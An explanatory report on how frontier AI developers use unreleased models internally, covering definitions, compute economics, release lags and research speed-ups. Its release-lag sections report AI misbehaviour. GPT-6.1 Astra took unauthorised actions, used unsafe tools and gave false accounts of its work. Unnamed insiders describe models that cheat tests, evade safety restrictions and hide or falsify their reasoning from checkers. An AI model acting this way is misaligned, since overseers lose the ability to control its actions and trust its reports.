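# Internal deployment of frontier AI models and who gains from the research they speed up

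## What internal deployment is and what can be kept inside

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that developed it, often before anyone outside can use it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at the AI developer Anthropic, used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 to do much of the translation of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Translating the original 535,496 lines took eleven days, with about 64 copies of the model working at the same time at the peak. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

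Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The code had been translated almost four weeks earlier.

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. They sell access to these models and also use them internally, including to build the next model. A developer can therefore benefit from a model before selling access to it. How much of that benefit reaches anyone else depends on what the company releases and when.

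### Between training and release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates internal deployment from development, the phase in which engineers build a system that is not yet operational. Testing comes between the two. Deployment starts when someone wants to keep the model's output, whereas testers run the model to learn what it can do and how it fails, and can discard the output afterwards.

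A company can go beyond internal deployment with a restricted release, which gives selected outside organisations access to the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A general release opens the model to any customer.

In practice these phases overlap. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the translation, and did not expect it to work. A few days in, most of Bun's own tests were passing and he decided to adopt the code, so his test became a deployment with the same model and task. Deployment can also begin before development ends. Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development.

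### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about what should count as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Both definitions are based on who has access to the system.

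Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that definition and use one based on what the model is used for. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers also have it. These are tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure. Their list covers AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems that all of this runs on.

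Some models satisfy both definitions. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, generating data, and tasks the model does largely by itself. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The exclusive definition leaves out some internal use, as Fable 5 shows. Suppose an Anthropic researcher uses the model to write training code in May and is still doing so in July, with the same permissions and supervision. Under Stix and colleagues' definition, her work stops counting as internal deployment once customers have Fable 5. Charnock and colleagues object to this because, they argue, most concerns depend on how much freedom the model has inside the company and what controls surround it.

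Charnock and colleagues' own definition can leave out systems that a developer never releases. Stix and colleagues cite TestGen-LLM, which Meta kept to itself and applied to the software of Instagram and Facebook. Work on a social network's apps does not obviously shape anyone's AI research, so such a system could stay exclusive and never count under the definition. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers are very likely to use their exclusive models for privileged tasks anyway, and they suggest the separate term "unreleased models" for discussing the risks peculiar to exclusivity. That answer seems right for general-purpose frontier models, which are good at both research and coding, but it is weaker for narrow tools, most of which Stix and colleagues also leave out of their analysis.

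Who gains from internal deployment depends on exclusivity, which determines whether rivals can do the same work with the same model, and on the kind of work, which determines what there is to gain. In this report, *internal deployment* means using a model inside the organization that developed it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. *Exclusive use* means the period in which only the developer can use the model.

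### How the inside version can differ

Even after a model's general release, employees and customers may not be using exactly the same system. Much of what outsiders believe about the differences is inference. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative because companies had published little about their internal systems in 2025.

Internal and public models differ most clearly in what they refuse. Developers train public models to turn down harmful requests, and they add filters and usage rules. Inside the company, according to Kwon and Casper, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The users are known employees, and an unrestricted model is more useful for research. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce a model's abilities, which gives a company some reason to loosen them for its own staff. An outside security researcher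 may therefore be refused help with a task that the internal version would complete.

Staff can also use more compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run a model. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can work for longer or make several attempts in parallel, and Charnock and colleagues note that this extra compute can raise a model's effective abilities far above what its training alone would suggest. Sumner's eleven days would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's employees do not pay for their usage.

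By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). A customer with enough money could buy as much time on a released model, so in this respect the researchers' advantage over customers is mostly a larger budget.

An AI model deployed inside a company can have access that outside customers cannot buy. Kwon and Casper list reading the company's private code, writing experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behavior. Google's engineers have had an assistant called "Gemini for Google", which the company trained on its proprietary data and did not offer outside, according to AI Frontiers' *The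 Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

OpenAI's use of its coding tool, Codex, is perhaps the more telling case, because OpenAI also sells Codex to the public. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Customers could not have used Codex for this because they don't have OpenAI's training run. OpenAI therefore keeps part of the advantage of using Codex internally even after the public can use it too.

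The comparison also changes over time. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal system on private data and connecting it to other tools, without a release schedule or customers who need a stable version.

### The model, its results and the methods

A developer that has used a model internally can decide separately whether to share the model, the results it has produced, and the methods staff have learned from using it.

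In the Bun case, the model, the result and the method came out on different dates. Anthropic announced the model on 9 June. The result reached customers on 17 June, when Anthropic began shipping its coding tool Claude Code with the Rust version of Bun, as Willison notes. Sumner published his full account of the method on 8 July.

That account is detailed enough for others to copy the procedure. One copy of the model wrote each piece of code. At least two others then looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing only the changed code and not the reasoning behind it. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. When the copies kept making the same kind of mistake, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also described his false starts. A few minutes into the full run, for example, the copies began to interfere with one another's unsaved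 work. A rival with a comparable model of its own can adopt all of this and avoid the failures.

A model's results can also leave the company while the model stays inside. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which retells an Axios report based on unnamed insiders, reports that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. A presented proof may still be wrong, but once it is published, other mathematicians can check it line by line without access to the model that helped write it.

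A company can also do the reverse and sell a model to everyone while keeping secret a better training technique that its researchers found with the model's help. How a company uses its models can have commercial value too. Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, concede that a developer that describes these uses may reveal its workflows to competitors or give them ideas for entirely new uses.

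The distinction between a model and its results is less clear when the results are training data. If Anthropic trains a later public model on data from Model 2, customers will get some benefit from a system they never had access to.

### Who gains, and how to count it

The developer's owners and staff benefit first, through profits, more valuable shares and a head start on the next product. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that the company's model Astra was probably its biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. His remark, which appears in Liberty's essay, is an executive's impression rather than a measurement. Customers gain when a product is worth more to them than its price. Rival developers may lose business, but they gain whenever they can learn from the leader's work. Outside scientists can build on published results, though they may struggle to extend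 them without the model. The public benefits if goods and services become better or cheaper, and bears some of the harm if things go wrong.

One innovation can benefit all of these groups because many people can use the same knowledge at once. Economists call goods that can be shared this way *non-rival*. For example, people can copy a proof or a bug fix at almost no cost, and a second user takes nothing away from the first. A chip is rival because nobody else can use it while one laboratory runs an experiment on it. A model is a mixed case, since anyone who holds the file of its trained parameters can copy it, but every run uses compute that is then unavailable to others.

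A *spillover* is value from an innovation that reaches others who don't pay the innovator for it. In one small example, Claude Code and a competing coding tool, OpenCode, both run on Bun, so OpenCode's users stand to benefit from a more stable version of Bun that Anthropic's staff and computers produced.

The benefit is harder to measure. It is the crashes and memory leaks that no longer happen, minus the 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the team then fixed. Three engineers' pay for a year would be the wrong measure, because Sumner says his team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but Willison writes that otherwise hardly anyone noticed.

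The *private return* on an innovation is what the innovator gains relative to what it spent. The *social return* is what everyone gains, including the innovator, relative to the same cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 million finding a cheaper way to train models and earns $15 million from it. Its customers receive services worth $20 million more to them than they pay, and other developers who learn of the technique save $10 million.

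- Private return: a net gain of $5 million on $10 million, or 50%.
- Social return: $45 million of value, hence a net gain of $35 million on the same $10 million, or 350%.
- Retained share, the part of the total value that the developer keeps: 15/45, or one third.

A company that considers only its private return will skip some work that is worth doing for society. AI Frontiers gives the example of fixing security flaws in freely available software that the whole industry uses. Whoever fixes them helps every competitor, so each company would rather leave the job to someone else.

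A developer can also gain more than society does. If it takes customers from a rival by launching much the same product three months earlier, it may earn a great deal, while society only gets the product three months sooner.

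## Why developers hold models back or release them

A developer that has trained a new model has limited compute on which to run it, and chips that are serving paying customers can't serve the company's own researchers at the same time. Releasing the model also lets rivals study it and criminals misuse it. How long the company keeps a model internal depends on how it weighs these drawbacks of release against the revenue the model would bring in.

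### When research is worth more than sales

A company that cares only about profit should keep compute for its researchers as long as the next unit produces research worth more than a customer would pay for that unit. Researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first, so each extra unit usually produces less valuable research than the one before, and at some point selling the compute becomes more profitable.

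In symbols, let K be the developer's total compute and x the part it uses inside. V(x) is the value of the research, and S(K − x) is the income from selling the rest. If both have diminishing returns, the total V(x) + S(K − x) is greatest where

V′(x) = S′(K − x)

which means that the last unit used inside earns exactly as much as the last unit sold. There is also an extreme case. If even the least useful experiment is worth more than the best-paying customer offers, the company should sell nothing.

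Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute for a week, and customers will pay $10,000 for each. The first 20 units used for the developer's own research are worth $50,000 each, the next 20 are worth $20,000, the 20 after that $8,000, and the remaining 40 only $3,000. The developer uses 40 units for research and sells 60. A better model then doubles the value of all its research. Units that were worth $8,000 for research are now worth $16,000, so the developer uses 60 and sells 40. Customers get a third less compute, although the company hasn't withdrawn any product.

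A shortage of compute doesn't by itself explain why a company would refuse to release a model, because the company could raise the price until only the customers with the most valuable uses were left. Anthropic did set a high price for Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives the price as $125 per million output tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. That is about three times what Anthropic charged for its public model Fable 5.2 in November. A company usually needs another reason, such as fear of rivals or misuse, to keep a model off the market altogether.

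The rule describes only the company's interest. S excludes any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay, so a developer may keep compute for a research project even when outsiders would have gained more from using it.

### What a research run costs

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, the engineer who translated Bun, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. After its first 650 ideas failed, Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis predicts. Mathematicians had previously shown this for at least 41.6% of them. In November an Anthropic mathematician separately presented a proof of the whole hypothesis.

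The primary source for the size of the run, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), reports 31 million output tokens over two sessions but gives no cost. The $1,250 figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who applied the highest public list price in November, $40 per million output tokens, and rounded up from $1,240.

If a researcher costs the company $300 an hour, including salary, shares and overheads (a figure no developer has confirmed), the $1,250 run breaks even by saving about 4.2 hours of the researcher's time. At Mythos Preview's price, the same tokens would cost about $3,900 and the run would have to save 13 hours. At the same hourly cost, the median OpenAI researcher, who was using $600 of model time a day in August, would need to save two hours a day.

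Larger runs have to save much more researcher time to justify their price. Anthropic used an internal research model to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers, into a form that a computer can check. This took about six billion output tokens and a little under two weeks. At $40 per million tokens, the run would cost $240,000, as much as 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, of a researcher's time at $300 an hour. People would almost certainly have needed longer than that to do the same work.

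But saved hours are worth money to the company only if it wanted the work done. Sumner is not a mathematician, and he made the request to challenge the model, not because it was part of anyone's research plan. Anthropic mostly got publicity and some knowledge of what its model could do, and neither has an obvious price per hour.

List price is also a poor guide to what a run costs the developer. The real cost is whatever the company gives up by doing the run. When chips would otherwise sit idle, for example overnight when fewer customers are working, that is little more than electricity. If electricity and upkeep came to a tenth of the list price, again an assumption, Sumner's run would have cost $125 and would break even after saving 25 minutes.

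When every chip is busy, the run displaces paying work, and the list price is closer to the run's true cost. Even then it can be too high, because many customers pay less than the list price. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly subscription allows up to about $2,500 of use at list prices. A subscriber who uses the full allowance therefore pays 8% of the list price, so $1,250 of that person's use brings in $100.

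But Parekh's estimate also leaves out some costs. He counts only output tokens, though developers charge for input too, and the copies of Claude had to read files and one another's reports. He also omits the time two Anthropic mathematicians then spent checking the result. His figure is best read as a rough indication that a run of this size is cheap compared with skilled staff.

### Reasons to hold a model back

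The value of research inside the company could grow far beyond these examples. Stix and colleagues argue that exclusive use will probably bring outsized economic benefits at some point. One benefit may be the automation of a developer's own AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Under the compute rule, V′ would then rise so far that selling access would look like a waste of chips. Their figure is a thought experiment, and reaching it would require enough compute to run all those artificial researchers and their experiments.

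Holding a model back also keeps it from competitors. Stix and colleagues expect this to matter most if the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, can take most of the market. A rival that could buy access to the leader's best model could use it to catch up. It might also train its own model on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

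Developers also have milder ways to keep rivals out. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but kept selling it to other customers and still let OpenAI use it for evaluation and safety work. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, citing Wired and TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that its use followed normal industry practice. A ban like this works less well when a customer hides its identity by using other accounts.

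Serving costs may also lead a company to sell a smaller model and keep the largest for its staff, because the more computation a model needs for each answer, the fewer customers the same chips can serve. This reason can weaken quickly as costs fall. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did better on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, at less than a third of the cost.

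Safety is the reason developers give most often for holding a model back. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes two dangers behind the decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Criminals could use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and ordinary users could trigger it by accident, especially in coding tools that run on their own computers. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before others found them.

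Keeping a model internal helps with both of those dangers because both involve outsiders. It helps much less if the model itself misbehaves, since an internal model may have broad access to the company's systems. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI therefore introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as people intend and can block its internal use.

### Reasons to release it

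Sales pay for the chips developers use, so a developer that stopped selling would have to fund research from savings or investors, and investors usually want evidence that customers will pay. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, shortly before it listed its shares. Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) describes them as the company's first models of that rank since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development. The listing raised $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. The timing suggests that the listing influenced the release, but a developer that releases models every few months will often have a release near any important date.

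Customers also find problems that employees miss. Stix and colleagues point out that released systems are more likely to go through several rounds of testing and to benefit from varied users' feedback. A developer can use this feedback to prepare for releasing a stronger model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview was to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous model and improve them there before making Mythos-class models widely available.

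Competition can push a developer to release a model, because holding it back loses customers while a rival sells a better product. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pausing less important projects and moving staff onto the company's main models. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes an urgent internal push before GPT-5.2 came out in December.

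Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the case for secrecy further. Once outsiders have an equally good model, a developer that holds its own back loses income without denying them any capability. OpenAI faced an early version of this problem with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that others could replicate the work very easily, and The Decoder suggests that the arrival of alternatives was part of the reason the harms OpenAI feared never appeared.

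### How long models have stayed inside

A release lag is the time between a model's first working use inside the company and its general availability outside. Developers seldom publish the first date, so most figures for the lag are minimum estimates that depend on when someone happened to mention the model.

GPT-2 is the usual historical example, although its dates measure the time from announcement to full release rather than the period of internal availability. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce convincing fake news. It released increasingly large versions from May and the full one in November. Some researchers approved of the delay, while others called it a publicity stunt. GPT-4 is a clearer example of internal availability because, according to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had it internally for six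 months before release.

The most detailed recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays the Journal's report, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and communicating its actions.

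Jain also said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became hard. According to Jain, OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk that the model would continue into actions it had no authority to take. Persistence made the model more useful for long tasks, but it may also have helped make it unfit for release.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, for use in later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and may be one of those versions. If so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the next flagship by only a month or so. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the immediate cost was the extra income from a better model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on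 the same day that Anthropic launched its competing model Sonnet 5.5.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first, on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Anthropic similarly divides access between two products. Any customer can use Fable 5.2, but Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that only verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.2.

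OpenAI had not released its mathematics model at all by 24 November, when *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios investigation, mentioned it (Mills, 2026). The company said in September that its technology had been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow, and an unreleased model later helped produce hundreds of proofs.

| Model | First known use inside | Access outside | Release lag | Stated or reported reason |
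|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announced February 2019; earlier use unknown | Full version, November 2019 | Nine months from announcement | Fear of mass-produced fake news |
| GPT-4 | Six months before release | General release, 2023 | Six months | Stix and colleagues give none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before its announcement | Selected organisations, April 2026 | No general release under this name | Hacking ability |
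| Claude Fable 5, same class as Mythos Preview | May 2026, when Sumner used it on Bun | General release, June 2026 | At least five weeks | Safeguards for models of this class had to come first |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before September 2026 | Selected organisations, then paying customers, September 2026 | Unknown | Strongest hacking abilities still restricted |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | About two months so far, at least | None for this model; unnamed staff cite safety in general |
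| GPT-6.1 Astra | Under test by September 2026 | None; OpenAI had planned October 2026 | Shelved | Unauthorised actions and false reports about them |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | General release, November 2026 | Unknown | None reported |

The rows for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 belong together because the two models are of the same class. Anthropic's staff were using a model of this class at least six weeks before the April announcement, and the public got one in June, so the lag was more than three months. Fable 5's row alone shows a much shorter lag.

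The evidence does not show that lags have fallen since GPT-4. The figure of five weeks is only a minimum, and a list of released models leaves out the longest waits, because a lag can't be calculated until the model is released. The mathematics model is still unreleased, so its lag is still growing.

### The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Mills reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. She describes a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some people want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

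Her sources give technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

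Mills's account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. That is a large number for a story of this kind, but both companies employ far more people, so "many employees" could mean a small minority. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of her sources said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to press their case in public.

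In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might move more slowly or withhold a model at its own expense. Anthropic added that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that the debate is taking place or commits to keeping future models inside.

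Sceptics can point to GPT-2, which also had a reputation for being too dangerous to release, and to the commercial appeal of owning a model too powerful to sell. But the story didn't obviously help Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* cites a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time that morning, before regular trading opened. Nobody has shown that the story caused the fall.

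Another reason for caution, according to Parekh, is that the insiders use far more compute than ordinary customers, on models that customers can't buy, so their impression of what AI can do is ahead of what most people will experience for some time. That explains why staff and the public might disagree about the danger, but it is no reason to think the staff are wrong about the models they use.

Mills also reports that some of her sources favour a compromise, in which a company would keep the model in-house and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get the results without unrestricted use of the model. Business Today, summarising her report, adds the researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks.

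### Are developers cutting back on release?

Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that developers might make less and less of their best AI available externally in order to gain a competitive advantage. They thought it likely that a growing number of systems would be used only inside the company, possibly for their whole service life. They argued that income from selling access could soon be small compared with what the company would gain by using the models itself.

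The release record of 2026 goes against the first part. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, Sonnet 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra fits the prediction least well. OpenAI rates it "High" for AI self-improvement, its measure of how far a model can speed up the development of new AI, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the company's first public model with that rating. A developer following the logic of the taper would keep such a model to itself, but OpenAI sold it to subscribers, with more monitoring and stricter filters.

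Income from sales still appears to matter a great deal to both companies. Each cut the price of its top public model by 20% in November, to $40 per million output tokens. A company moving compute away from customers would be more likely to raise prices. But the models had also become cheaper to run, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on one of its tests. With savings like that, a developer could serve more customers and still give its researchers a larger share of the chips.

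Anthropic's listing is ambiguous in the same way. Investors who valued the company at $1.5 trillion presumably expected large future sales, but some may have been paying for what its internal models could discover. Safe Superintelligence, which Stix and colleagues mention, already asks investors to fund research while it sells no products. It says its only product will be a safe AI far beyond human ability. Its funding shows that the extreme case of the compute rule can attract money. But Safe Superintelligence never had sales to cut, so its example is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Anthropic would give up their customers.

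The second part of the prediction has been more accurate. Mythos Preview never had a general release, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and OpenAI's mathematics model was still internal in late November. If Mills's sources are right, both companies' unreleased models are also far more powerful than their public ones. But Anthropic describes the internal model that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which it sells.

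The motive is harder to judge. The companies say they hold models back for safety, while Stix and colleagues expected competition to be the reason, and a company protecting an advantage would have a strong incentive to call it caution. The safety explanation is fairly convincing for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners for the restricted release included Google, which trains rival frontier models. Anthropic limited the partners to defensive security work, so Google could not simply use the model to build a competitor, but a developer that mainly wanted to deny rivals access would probably not have included one. The faults OpenAI described in GPT-6.1 Astra are also unlikely to be a cover story, because they are specific and embarrassing.

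Stix and colleagues gave no date, and their argument is strongest once AI can fully replace researchers, so one year of continued releases can't refute it. The number of new models on sale may also be a poor measure of a taper. Under the compute rule, a taper could begin while every model remained available, if customers faced rising prices and tighter usage limits as the company's own staff used more of its compute.

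## How much a model speeds up its developer's research

A developer benefits from using compute for research only if the research goes faster or better than it otherwise would. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster research advances with a model than without AI help. At a speed-up of 2, a company makes two years' progress in one.

Nobody can directly measure how much a model speeds up its developer's research, because no developer runs a second copy of itself without AI for comparison. Companies measure the intermediate steps instead. Staff use a model, the model writes code and runs experiments, some experiments produce findings, and some findings go into a better model. Model use and code output are the easiest to count, and they have grown much more than any of the later steps.

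### Hours, code and opinions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation ran coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision) for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total time people worked. The heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 of model time a day at customer prices, while the median user consumed $600.

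An hour of an agent's time doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of a person's time, because an agent may finish a day's work in ten minutes or spend all night on a dead end. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code came from older automatic tools. But this share doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If the total amount of code stayed the same, the company might be no faster.

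The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When code takes little effort to write, engineers also take on work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably not have had anyone spend that long on them.

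In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold mean gain with the same model. A few very high answers can raise a mean while barely moving a median, so the median is the safer figure for a typical employee.

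Both figures are still opinions. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raises the same problem with Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It cites its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

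The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure relies partly on informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

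The increase could still be informative even if the level is wrong. If the same people exaggerated by the same factor each time, the gain really would have doubled. But the polls were informal, so the same people may not have answered each time, or may not have judged themselves in the same way.

### Experiments and completed tasks

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. The number rose along with their use of Codex. But the company's compute also grew significantly, and a researcher with more chips can run more experiments without help from AI. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two causes.

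OpenAI's internal help channel provides more modest but perhaps cleaner evidence. Researchers now post fewer technical questions there, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where they ask them instead. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. More compute would normally mean more technical problems, so agents probably reduced the time researchers spent waiting for a colleague's help.

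OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

An intervention can be one sentence or an afternoon's work. Suppose an agent completes a task that would take a researcher six hours alone. If she steps in twice, for 15 minutes each time, she spends a twelfth of the time she would have needed. If she spends three hours correcting the agent, she only halves her time. Both cases count as successes with interventions. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are likely to be common in open-ended research.

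Anthropic uses a stricter definition, counting a Claude Code session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of OpenAI's successes would probably fail this test, so the two companies' rates aren't comparable. Anthropic also uses a copy of Claude to judge the sessions, and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes Claude tends to make.

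Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that listed more than sixty AI research and development tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

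Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal documents and Slack messages, and its own models rated the work. The models may have rated it too highly, and they may have missed decisions that left no written record, such as a choice made in conversation about which experiment to drop.

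People still assign and supervise the work at AL4, so a headline such as Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* does not mean that Claude has replaced a quarter of the researchers. The index can also jump when many tasks move up a level at about the same time. If a large group of tasks was just below AL4 in February, a fairly small improvement in the model could account for much of the rise.

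OpenAI classified its own agents' output with the same list of tasks. Every category of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Planning may account for a larger share of their influence, because a one-paragraph plan can determine a month's work.

### Findings

The clearest gains in research itself come from problems with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, since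 it depends on how inefficient the original program was.

In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of this gap. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

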